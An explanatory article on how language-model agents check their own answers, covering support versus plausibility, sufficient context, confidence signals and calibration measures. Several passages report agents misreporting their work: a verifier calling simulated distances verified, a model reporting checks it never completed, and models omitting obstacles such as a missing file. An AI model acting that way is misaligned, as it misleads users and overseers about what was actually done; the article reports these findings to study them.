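# Metacognitive self-evaluation in language-model agents: checking an answer and going back when its support is missing

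## What does it mean for an agent to evaluate its own answer?

In metacognitive self-evaluation, a language-model agent checks its own answer, then decides whether to deliver it, repair it, look for more data, or say that no answer is available. The word "metacognitive" comes from psychology, where it covers people's judgements about their own thinking and how they use those judgements. AI researchers borrowed it because the practical problem is similar. After an agent has searched documents and run calculations, its answer reads equally well whether or not that work supports it.

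### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It answers a question by generating one piece at a time, and it retains nothing between calls. Its output depends only on the parameters learned in training and the text in its context window, which is the stretch of text it can process at once. This includes the question, the instructions, any documents, and its own output so far.

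On its own, a language model can only write text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as search for certain words, run code or open a file. An ordinary program called the harness carries out the request and puts the result into the context window for the model to read. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and defines it as something that acts, observes the effects and adapts what it does next. The harness builds the prompts, runs the tools and calls the model repeatedly with no person in between. It also schedules checks and recovery, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes in its own definition.

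This division of labour complicates the idea that an agent evaluates its own answer. The harness often calls the same model twice, prompting it first to answer and then to find faults in that answer. Van Duijn and colleagues remark that it is debatable whether the model or the harness then does the reflecting. For most purposes the question can stay open, as long as "self" means the whole system that produced the answer.

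### Where the idea comes from

The American developmental psychologist John Flavell named metacognition in the 1970s and defined it as knowledge and control of cognition. He had in mind ordinary experiences such as noticing that one thing is harder to learn than another, or thinking that a supposed fact needs double-checking. His 1979 article proposed studying how people monitor their own thinking.

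Much of the work on language models starts from a later scheme, which Nelson and Narens (1990) set out in *Metamemory*. They split cognition into an object level, which does the work, such as recalling a name, and a meta level, which keeps a model of how that work is going. Through monitoring, the meta level receives information about the state of the object level. Through control, it starts an action, lets it continue or ends it. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking tells the speaker nothing about the other end, so the scheme needs monitoring as a separate component.

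A student deciding when to stop studying uses both monitoring and control. The student judges how well they have learned an item, compares that with the level needed for the exam, and keeps studying until the two match. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens cite, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. They later recalled 49% of the items. If they did stop when they felt sure, their control worked correctly but their monitoring was wrong. An agent's checking loop can fail in the same way, running as designed but stopping too soon because the agent misjudges its answer.

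The two psychologists also treated people's reports about their own minds as readings from an imperfect instrument, to be tested for distortion as an optics researcher tests a telescope. The same approach suits a model that outputs "90% sure". That number is data, and its usefulness depends on how often answers given with that confidence are correct.

Two more terms from this research changed meaning when they were applied to models. For Nelson and Narens, a feeling of knowing is a judgement about whether something a person cannot currently recall is still in memory. A judgement of learning predicts whether something the person can recall now will still be there at a later test. They treated confidence in an answer already given as a third kind of judgement. In the literature on models, feeling of knowing now means a forecast before the attempt, and Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation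 in Large Language Models*, uses judgement of learning for confidence after it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses simple prompts for the two stages. Before the attempt, the model receives a problem and is told to estimate its chance of success without solving anything. Afterwards, it receives the problem again with its own answer and is asked for the probability that the answer is correct.

A forecast need not come as a stated percentage. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, ask the model whether it can answer a question *q* and read off the probabilities that it assigns to the words "yes" and "no":

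$$J(q) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid q)}{P(\text{yes} \mid q) + P(\text{no} \mid q)}$$

If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. The forecast can be wrong in two ways. Fu and colleagues call it an illusion when the model signals that it can answer but then answers wrongly, which leads an agent to skip a search it needed. They call it an omission when the model signals that it can't answer although its answer would have been right, which leads the agent to search unnecessarily.

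### The loop in five steps

Suppose a user asks an agent how many people a company employed in Spain in 2023. The agent finds the figure 1,900 in the company's annual report, but that figure is for "Iberia", which also includes Portugal.

1. Attempt: the agent works through the task and drafts an answer, 1,900.
2. Check: it sets the draft against the data it has collected and finds that the only source for 1,900 covers two countries.
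3. Decide: a rule or a further judgement turns that finding into a choice. The report does not establish a number for Spain, so the draft should not go out as it stands.
4. Go back or stop: the agent returns to the search step and looks for a breakdown by country. With a clean check, or with no budget left, it would stop.
5. Deliver: the agent hands over a figure for Spain with its source, or says that the published figure lumps Spain and Portugal together.

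The second step is monitoring, and the third and fourth are control. The trigger is the signal or rule that starts another pass, and it can be crude. One harness might send every answer back once, whatever its quality, while another might send back only answers for which the model outputs a confidence below 60%.

The check in the example tests support, meaning whether the data the agent has seen are enough to establish the answer. The draft would probably have passed a plausibility check, which tests whether 1,900 sounds about right for a company of that size.

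### Four kinds of second attempt

"Trying again" covers several procedures, which differ in what the new attempt gets to see.

| Second attempt | What it starts from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | The question alone | The harness clears the context and asks again; the agent may well open the same report and copy the same 1,900 |
| Revision | The question and the old answer | The model rereads its draft and rewrites it as "about 1,900, including Portugal" |
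| Majority vote | The question alone, several times over | Five separate runs give 1,900 three times and 1,400 twice, and the harness delivers 1,900 |
| Looping back | The work up to an earlier step, plus what the check found | The agent keeps the annual report, returns to the search and looks for a table by country |

An agent can retry blindly or take a majority vote over several runs (self-consistency) without diagnosing what went wrong. The vote only counts agreement, so it will select a mistake that most runs share. When the agent revises, it can see its old answer, which helps if the fault is visible in the text, but it may also copy the mistake. Looping back to an earlier step usually means redoing everything after it, but it lets the agent search specifically for what was missing.

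Actual systems mix these approaches. Self-Refine, an early method that van Duijn and colleagues describe, is almost purely revision. It uses one model with separate prompts for a draft, feedback and an improved version, in sequence and without branching. Tree of Thoughts loops back. The model proposes several next steps in a puzzle and scores them in a separate call, and the harness can abandon a poor branch and resume from an earlier point. Reflexion is harder to classify. After a failed attempt, the model writes down a lesson and keeps it in memory for the next attempt, which is therefore neither a blind retry nor a rewrite of the old answer.

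The same textbook raises an awkward question about all such methods: if a model can produce a better answer on request, why did it not give that answer in the first place? This is easiest to explain for looping back, since the agent may return from the earlier step with a document it did not have before. In pure revision, the agent has only the old text and a new instruction.

### What the word claims

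Applied to an agent, "metacognition" names a function in which some part of the system judges the system's own work, and that judgement can affect what happens next. The term implies nothing about whether the agent is conscious. van Duijn and colleagues list metacognition among the capacities that could in principle exist without consciousness or sentience. Higher-order theories of consciousness do tie it to a metacognitive mechanism, but that mechanism monitors perceptual states, which is very different from prompting an agent to reread a draft. Fu and colleagues state that their training method neither reproduces nor tests the process behind the human feeling of knowing.

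A more practical problem is that people use the word "metacognition" loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Some papers use the word for a model's estimate of its own competence from its internal states. Others use it for the model's belief that it knows a claim, true or not, and many use it simply for reflecting on an output and revising it. One much stricter proposal requires observable signs that the model changed its strategy when the task's constraints changed, and that its performance would otherwise have dropped. We can learn little about a model's written self-criticism from evidence that its confidence score is accurate. Van Duijn and colleagues sensibly ask of each finding what exactly the system monitors, how anyone knows, and whether the result controls anything. They find the evidence weakest on control.

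### Doubt without action

Nelson and Narens allowed for a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) applies this idea to agents, where a model may carry signals about its own reliability but not use them when choosing what to do.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. In 19 of those, an agent acknowledged the contrary evidence but carried on anyway. For example, one verifier noted that a set of distances was "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. In 14 runs, an agent voiced doubt, such as "please verify", and nobody acted on it. In 41 runs, the contrary evidence was in an agent's input but was never mentioned, which looks more like a failure of monitoring. Because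 every run in the sample failed, the counts don't measure how often agents notice a contradiction and correct the error.

Experiments with planted evidence support the same conclusion, though less precisely. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models a growing set of documents, some of them misleading, and then asked for a recommendation. Of the four smaller models the study focused on, the one that most often acknowledged the contradictions also gave dangerous advice most often. However, the automatic graders agreed poorly with human graders, and Yu and colleagues present the result as a qualitative diagnosis.

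*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) let 20 models keep or withdraw each answer after giving it and, in a separate task, ask for a hint before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, yet it answered without a hint 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets this as monitoring without regulation, but the gap between the two is smaller than it appears because answering directly was mostly the right choice. A hint halved the credit, so asking for one improved the expected score only when the model was more likely than not to be wrong, and Sonnet earned 91% of the full credit on that task.

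A model can also have some capacity for control but lack the monitoring needed to trigger it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), the confidence that models stated while working through a problem did not indicate which of their steps were wrong. However, the models could often repair a faulty step when the experimenters marked it with an expression of uncertainty.

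*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports interventions on models' internal activity which indicate that confidence helps determine whether a model answers or abstains. That work tested factual recall, so it does not establish whether confidence also helps determine whether a model abandons a path midway through a long piece of reasoning. Either way, an agent's designer can build the link between checking and correcting into the harness. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a search agent with a separate monitor that detects when the reasoning stops agreeing with the retrieved documents and then triggers a correction.

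## When is an answer supported by the data, and when is it only plausible?

Suppose a retailer asks an agent which sales region had the largest drop in return rate (the share of sold items that customers send back) from the first quarter to the second. The agent answers West, from 8.0% to 5.1%. The answer looks plausible because the rates are of an ordinary size, the 2.9-point drop is larger than any other region's, and the answer names a region, as the question requires.

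The agent had read all the monthly files for the first quarter and for the other regions. For West's second quarter, though, it had opened only April (5.0%) and May (5.2%), and its 5.1% is the average of those two. June's rate was 11.1%. If West sold the same number of items each month, its rate for the whole quarter was

$$\frac{5.0 + 5.2 + 11.1}{3} = 7.1\%$$

and the fall was only 0.9 points. North's rate fell by 1.5 points, so North is the right answer.

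The agent used real figures and calculated correctly, but two months of data can't establish a rate for three. Its answer could still have been right by luck. West would have beaten North with any June rate below 9.3%, and the agent's answer would have been exact with a June rate of 5.1%, but in either case the agent would have had no better grounds for giving it.

### Four properties that come apart

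An answer can be good in four ways. It is plausible if it fits general knowledge and expectation. It is correct if it matches the facts. It is responsive if it answers the user's question, for the right quantity, period and scope. It is supported if the data the agent has seen establish it, so that a careful reader who accepted those data would have to accept the answer. A June file that the agent hasn't opened provides no support, even if it is in the same folder as the April and May files.

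| Answer, and what lies behind it | Plausible | Correct | Supported | Responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "West, from 8.0% to 5.1%", without June | yes | no | no | yes |
| "North, by 1.5 points", from all the files | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "North", as a guess | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "West averaged 5.1% over April and May" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "North, by 1.5 points", from all the files, but a clerk typed 11.1% for a true June rate of 5.1% | yes | no | yes | yes |

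If an agent guesses North and happens to be right, it earns full marks on any benchmark that scores only final answers. The guess is still a bad sign, because the same method will fail on other questions and the user can't tell the right guesses from the wrong ones.

The user wants a correct answer, but an agent has no answer key, so it can't test for correctness directly. Support is the nearest property it can test. Plausibility is much easier to judge, but it misleads in both directions. An agent that relies on it would accept the West answer, and might also throw out the June figure because 11.1% looks like a mistake next to 5.0% and 5.2%.

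### Flavell's four questions as a scored prompt

Flavell's 1979 article on metacognition lists things people can check when they review their own work. As Oh and Gobet (2025) describe it in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, the list covers whether the result is coherent as a whole, plausible, consistent with what the person already knows, and goal-conducive, meaning that it brings the person closer to their goal.

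Oh and Gobet turn Flavell's theory into an algorithm with three phases. The system first judges how hard the task is (monitor), then picks a strategy and carries it out (generate), then evaluates the outcome (verify) and uses that evaluation in the next round. They object that existing methods start writing immediately and check afterwards, when a poor opening has already harmed the answer. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

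Oh (2025), in *Before you ‹think›, monitor*, built a version and tested it. The model rates a problem's difficulty from 0 to 1 without solving it. It then picks one of 20 strategies, such as "percentage calculations" or "linear equations", and works through the problem with an allowance of 400 to 800 tokens (pieces of text), depending on the difficulty. In a further call, the same model gives its solution a score from 0 to 1 on each of Flavell's four counts:

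- coherence: whether the steps connect logically
- plausibility: whether the approach is reasonable
- consistency: whether the calculations are correct
- goal-conduciveness: whether the solution answers the question

It also writes two or three sentences on what went right or wrong. If the mean of the four scores is at least 0.85, the loop stops. Otherwise the model uses the scores to rate the difficulty again and makes another attempt, up to a total of three. The harness returns the attempt with the highest mean.

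With this procedure, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly solved 75.4% of 659 school-level arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. It solved 68.4% with Self-Refine and 67.1% with Self-Verification, which generates several candidate answers and tests each by working backwards to the problem. The procedure took 38% longer per problem than Self-Refine and 28% longer than Self-Verification.

It's hard to credit the four questions with that gain, because Oh ran the test once, on one model, and did not try the procedure without them. Oh explains the gain by saying that rating the difficulty beforehand produced better first attempts, and about 70% of the problems needed only one cycle. The stopping rule is also lenient, because an average can hide a bad score. A solution that scores 1.0 on three counts and 0.4 on its calculations averages exactly 0.85, so it passes.

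The experiment leaves a bigger gap for an agent that collects its own data. A GSM8K problem comes with all the numbers needed to solve it, so the experiment could not test what happens when one is missing. None of Oh's four scores depends on whether the agent has read enough data to support its answer. The West answer would do well on all four because its steps connect, comparing quarterly rates is a reasonable approach, 8.0 minus 5.1 is 2.9, and it names a region.

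### When is there enough to go on?

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, study exactly this question for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a harness searches a collection of documents and puts what it finds into the model's context window before the model answers. They call a context sufficient if it contains all the information necessary for a definitive answer. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. In their formal version, a question $Q$ with a context $C$ has sufficient context under this condition:

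$$\exists A' : A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given the information in } C$$

Here, "plausible" means only that $A'$ is the kind of thing that could answer the question, such as a place if the question is about someone's birthplace.

A passage can be on topic without supporting an answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on the causes of 404 errors, such as mistyped addresses and deleted pages, is highly relevant but doesn't help answer the question.

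The definition of sufficient context doesn't mention the agent's answer, so an agent can test for sufficiency using only the question and the documents, before drafting anything. A test for entailment also needs a claim, because it checks whether anyone who accepts a passage must also accept that claim. With only the April and May data, the context is insufficient for West's quarterly rate, whatever answer the agent has in mind. Even when the context is sufficient, the agent's answer may be unsupported. If the agent has read all the files and still answers West, it has enough data, but the data establish a different answer.

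Joren and colleagues examined how often models answer when the context is insufficient. They put 115 deliberately difficult questions, each paired with a context, to five models, and had people label whether each context was sufficient. The models should mostly have declined to answer the 52 or so questions whose context was insufficient.

| Model (all from 2024) | Declined | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
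|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 9.6% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 7.7% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8% | 9.6% | 34.6% |

The models answered between 27% and 50% of the time, and all except GPT-4o got most of those answers wrong. These models are now old and the sample is small, so the rates don't indicate how current models behave.

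A model may give more wrong answers with insufficient documents than with none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when it had no documents and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. They attribute this to the model becoming more confident when it has any context. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because the second figure covers only the questions for which the documents were insufficient, and those may be harder.

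On larger benchmarks, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues sorted these correct but unsupported answers by possible cause. Some are lucky guesses on questions with even odds, such as yes-or-no questions or which of two bands has more members. In other cases the model filled a gap from memory. For example, one question asked about an actress's role in *Married... with Children*, but the documents named the actresses without their roles. Sometimes the automatic judge had mislabelled the context. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of these answers, although many remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without documents.

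### Checking an answer claim by claim

Two recent projects contain most of the parts of a working support check. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to judge the goals, plans and actions (GPA) in recorded agent runs. Its judge for logical consistency began with a short rubric, which an automatic prompt optimiser expanded into a 12-part checklist. The judge caught 57.9% of the relevant errors in a set of research-agent runs with the short rubric and 88.8% with the checklist, as scored by another language model. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents write test questions from public financial, legal and other professional documents. The system has to make sure that its own reference answers are sound.

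The check starts by splitting the answer into claims, because a correct conclusion can come with an unsupported remark. One of Chen and colleagues' questions was whether a 33% rise in the allowance for credit losses (money set aside for loans that borrowers may not repay) at SouthState, an American bank, meant that its loans had become riskier. The filings did not support that conclusion, since total loans had grown by 39% and the allowance had fallen from 1.37% of loans to 1.31%. All six models they tested answered this correctly, but each added an unsupported claim. Three attributed the change in the allowance to the bank's acquisitions, which the filings don't establish.

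Unsupported facts or inferences appeared in 85.9% of the failed finance answers, and errors of computation or units appeared in 32.6%. Language models graded the answers, and a single bad item failed the whole answer. On a sample of 60 answers, their grades matched those of human graders on 96.7% of the individual items.

The checker then looks for the tool output or passage that supports each claim. Jia and colleagues' checklist has the judge trace every specific price, date or measurement back to a retrieval. It also lists phrases that are suspect when no earlier step supports them, such as "we know that" and "as we determined earlier", and open admissions such as "I will assume". Another item covers code that only prints a description of a search without running it. In one run, an agent had planned to look up a statistic from the organisation Girls Who Code about the falling share of women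 in computer science. Instead it wrote that it recalled the figures, a fall from 37% to 24% over three decades. Its final answer, "30 years", may have been right, but no tool output supported it.

A passage may exist and still be about something slightly different from the claim, so the next step is to check whether the passage entails the claim. The agents in VADE check whether the quotation and the claim match on the company or person, period, unit, accounting basis and population. Joren and colleagues give a simple example of an inference that a checker should reject, which is that Bob was born in New York because his mother was. Likewise, a file with West's April rate doesn't entail a claim about the quarter.

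Completeness concerns the data the agent left out. It matters most for totals, averages, superlatives and claims that something does not exist, because one missing item can overturn any of these. The safest method is to write down what the question requires before looking at what the agent has. "Which region fell most" requires six monthly rates for every region, and West has only five. VADE searches the sources for omissions that would change the answer. Jia and colleagues' checklist has the judge list the steps of the agent's plan and mark those the agent skipped. This catches the omission if the agent planned to read June and forgot, but not if June was never in the plan. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that identifies the missing item and searches again.

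Finally, the checker recomputes every number, preferably with ordinary code. In VADE, code redoes each arithmetic step and confirms that each quotation appears word for word in its source. West's arithmetic passes, since 5.1 is the average of 5.0 and 5.2. But setting up the calculation properly exposes a further gap. A quarterly rate is an average of the monthly rates $r_m$ weighted by monthly sales $s_m$:

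$$r = \frac{\sum_m s_m r_m}{\sum_m s_m}$$

The plain average is right only if sales were equal in all three months. If April and May had equal sales but June accounted for less than about 23% of the quarter's total, West's rate would be below 6.5% and West would be the right answer after all. The agent therefore needs the sales figures as well as the June rate.

Applied to the original answer, the procedure gives this:

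| Claim | Data behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| West's first-quarter rate was 8.0% | January to March files | Passes |
| West's second-quarter rate was 5.1% | April and May files | Arithmetic passes; completeness fails, because June is missing |
| No other region's rate fell further | All files for the other regions, plus West's fall of 2.9 points | Fails, because it depends on the 5.1% |

At this stage the agent has found that it has no basis for answering West, but West could still be correct. Only the June file and the sales figures can show whether it is.

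### Where a support check goes wrong

In practice, a language model usually has to judge whether a passage entails a claim, and it makes mistakes. On the 115 human-labelled pairs, Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, judged sufficiency correctly 93% of the time. A model trained specifically for entailment recognised only 73% of the sufficient contexts, even though it was given the benchmark's answer. Some of that shortfall arises because entailing the benchmark's answer is a stricter test than sufficiency. For example, if that answer concerns one person and the documents describe another with the same name, the documents can be sufficient without entailing it.

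Judging a whole run is harder than judging one passage. Human review found that Jia and colleagues' consistency judge, when given a hand-written prompt, caught 94.8% of the high-impact consistency errors but only 58.8% of the low-impact ones. Its measured precision was 76%, but Jia and colleagues think the true figure is higher because the original annotators missed some real errors. A model may also report checks it never completed, as Chen and colleagues saw when they gave the steps of their system to a smaller model.

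If the source is wrong, even a perfect support check will pass a false answer. Joren and colleagues accept this. Under their definition, a context can be sufficient and still contain an incorrect answer, because an agent at work has no answer key to compare it with. Support also depends on which documents the agent selected. VADE rigorously tests whether each conclusion follows from the evidence by having a second agent derive it from the same evidence without seeing the first agent's result. In one case the two agents agreed, but the full sources supported a better answer than the selected evidence did, and repeating the derivation could not have revealed this.

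The hardest cases are sound answers that no single passage states. Joren and colleagues imagine a context in which Ali lives in Paris and took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. They count this as sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because nobody can take a train from Paris, Texas, to France, though the context doesn't say so. A judge that requires a quotation for every step would reject the answer, while a more lenient one might also accept the claim about SouthState's acquisitions, which sounds like common sense too. No definition cleanly separates these two kinds of answer, but an agent can at least mark which steps rely on its own background knowledge, so that the user can decide whether to accept them.

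Joren and colleagues advise against declining every time the context falls short, because this would throw away many correct answers. They fitted a formula that combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and had the system decline to answer where an error was most likely. The share of correct answers among the questions it still answered rose by up to 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, compared with using confidence alone. But for Gemma on one set of multi-step questions, where it was right only 18.4% of the time overall, the formula gave the sufficiency label no weight.

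## What can tell an agent that its answer may be wrong?

Tracing every claim in an answer back to its source is slow, and the judge that does it makes mistakes, so harness designers look for quicker warning signs. One is the model's confidence in its answer, which Joren and colleagues combined with their sufficiency label. Others come from the probabilities the model assigned to its text, repeated attempts, the model's internal activity, and events outside the model, such as a failed test.

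### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is a number that the model writes on request. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) ask the model for a number from 0 to 1 before the attempt and another after it, much as *Beyond Calibration* does. Unlike in *Beyond Calibration*, the model gives the second number in the same output as the solution. It must also support that number with a reason specific to the attempt, which keeps it from falling back on a habitual value such as 0.8.

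The forecast takes one short call, and the later rating takes only a few extra tokens. The model makes the forecast before doing any work, so the forecast can't reflect a calculation error or a file that turned out to be missing. The later rating can reflect such problems, but a model that overlooked June when comparing return rates may well overlook it again when rating its answer.

Confidence ratings given after an attempt also vary more between problems than between attempts at the same problem. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried the same problem several times, its ratings had a median standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 0.270 across problems. A harness can use such ratings to pick out problems that need more work, but they are little help in choosing between answers to the same problem.

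### Token probabilities

The harness can multiply the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in an answer to get the probability of the whole answer. Long answers have lower products just because they are long, so it is common to take the geometric mean of the $n$ token probabilities $p_i$ instead:

$$\bar{p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. The model already computes the token probabilities, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. However, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) points out that not every provider releases them.

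Token probabilities partly measure how predictable the wording is. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but each gets only part of the probability. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, training on human feedback can also shift the probabilities, so they may reflect the model's knowledge less closely.

The probability of the final answer is also a poor measure of uncertainty when a model reasons in writing first. By the time the agent writes its final line about return rates, its reasoning already states that West fell by 2.9 points, so "West" is almost certain to come next, however poor the reasoning was. To measure the uncertainty in the reasoning, the harness would have to have the model generate it several times.

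### Agreement among samples

The repeated runs behind a majority vote can also provide a warning sign, since the harness can treat disagreement among them as a reason for doubt. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, allows for differences in wording. It puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. In a simple version, with $p_c$ as the share of samples in group $c$, the entropy is

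$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

If ten runs on the question about employees in Spain give 1,900 six times, in various wordings, and 1,400 four times, the entropy is 0.97 bits, compared with 0 if all ten runs agree. The harness has to generate ten answers instead of one and compare them, and with an agent each answer may require a full round of searches and calculations.

The entropy formula doesn't take correctness into account. An agent gets an entropy of 0 whether it answers North ten times or West ten times. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability $q$ on each independent run, the chance that $n$ runs all agree on it is $q^n$. For five runs, that is about 3% when $q$ is 0.5 and 90% when $q$ is 0.98. More runs give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers West, but they don't establish whether West is correct. If the agent's usual plan opens only the April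 and May files, every run will produce the same 5.1%.

Asking other models helps only if they make different mistakes, and often they don't. On the general-knowledge questions that Moran and Whiting took from the SQuAD benchmark, a single common factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in which questions models got right. In an extreme case, Cacioli's test battery included six questions with deliberately misleading features, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong. When asked, those 17 kept all six answers and bet that each was right.

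### Classifiers on internal activations

As a model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that carry information from one layer to the next. Researchers can record the activations $h$ at the end of an answer, label many such answers right or wrong, and train a classifier to predict the label. A common choice is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

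Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The classifier then takes very little compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. Liu and colleagues describe one such classifier that improved decisions about when to use a tool. They also report that difficulty predictions are less reliable on hard or unfamiliar tasks, which is where an agent most needs them. If a model firmly holds a false belief, its activations may look much like those for a true one.

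### External evidence

Failed tests, tool errors and missing files don't depend on what the model believes, so they can expose a mistake that the model makes every time. If an agent's program crashes, for example, the harness can read the error code directly. The main drawback is that someone has to write the tests, and running them can be slow.

Tests can be wrong, and they cover only what their writer thought of. Some outside evidence is also ambiguous, since an empty search result can mean that the data don't exist or that the query was bad. Many failures raise no error. In the return-rate example, the missing June file produced no error message because the agent never tried to open it.

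The agent also has to report the problems it finds. In two tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. It should also match how often answers given that score are right, which they call calibration. A score can do well on one and badly on the other.

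The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. With the ten equal-width bins that Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, use, the formula for $k$ answers is

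$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{k}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 points |
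| 85% | 6 | 1 | 17% | 68 points |

There are 4 × 6 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs, and the two are tied in 8:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{15 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 8}{24} = 0.79 \qquad \text{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.6 \times 0.68 = 0.49$$

The model ranks its right answers above its wrong ones fairly well, but its stated confidence is far too high. A second model that also got four of the ten right but stated 40% confidence every time would have a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence would not help find the mistakes. Li and colleagues score this ability as 1 minus the calibration error, which would give the second model a perfect score.

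Bad calibration is the easier fault to repair. Given enough answers already known to be right or wrong, a harness can learn to convert the first model's 95% to 75% and its 85% to 17%, without changing the order of the answers. No such conversion can separate the second model's answers, because they all have the same score.

The uncorrected numbers can still cause errors in a gate, a rule that sends only some answers back for another pass. A gate that returns answers below 60% confidence would let all ten of the first model's answers through. With a 90% threshold, it would return six. Its detection rate, the share of wrong answers it returns, would be 5 out of 6, or 83%. Its false alarm rate, the share of right answers it returns, would be 1 out of 4, or 25%.

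### Nine models on 100 problems

Cao and colleagues applied both measures to nine models. Each model attempted the same 100 text, code and image problems, stating its confidence before and after. To pass, a score needed an AUROC of at least 0.60 and a calibration error of at most 0.15. Cao and colleagues tested the two scores separately, then tested a combined score from a small classifier that they fitted to each model, which made six results per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to pass all six. Seven of the nine models had these results for their uncorrected scores:

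| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at least 0.60 | 0.745 | 0.132 | 0.112 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 | 0.158 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.165 | 0.298 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 | 0.369 | 0.455 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.495 | 0.408 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.465 | 0.528 |
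| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.466 | 0.518 |

Gemini 3 Flash resembles the first model in the worked example. Its forecasts ranked the problems well (AUROC 0.818) but were off by an average of 46.5 points. The fitted classifier ranked them about as well (0.834) and cut the calibration error to 0.149, just inside the limit. Gemma 4's forecasts ranked the problems little better than chance. The classifier reduced the calibration error to 0.044, the lowest in the table's group, but raised the AUROC to only 0.699. Cao and colleagues class Gemma 4 as having no metacognitive signal, which seems harsh, since its confidence after the attempt passed their test for ranking.

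With only 100 problems, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. Sonnet's good calibration may also be partly due to its accuracy. It solved 58% of the problems, more than any other model, while MiniMax M2.7 solved 27%. If both had stated 70% confidence every time, Sonnet's calibration error would have been 0.12 and MiniMax's 0.43. Sonnet did rank its answers better than chance, so it wasn't repeating one number, but it might not have passed on a harder set of problems.

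### Is this self-knowledge?

A model can accurately rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct without knowing anything about itself. Some questions are long, obscure or technical, and most models get them wrong. A model that recognises such questions can lower its confidence on them, and it would predict another model's mistakes just as well.

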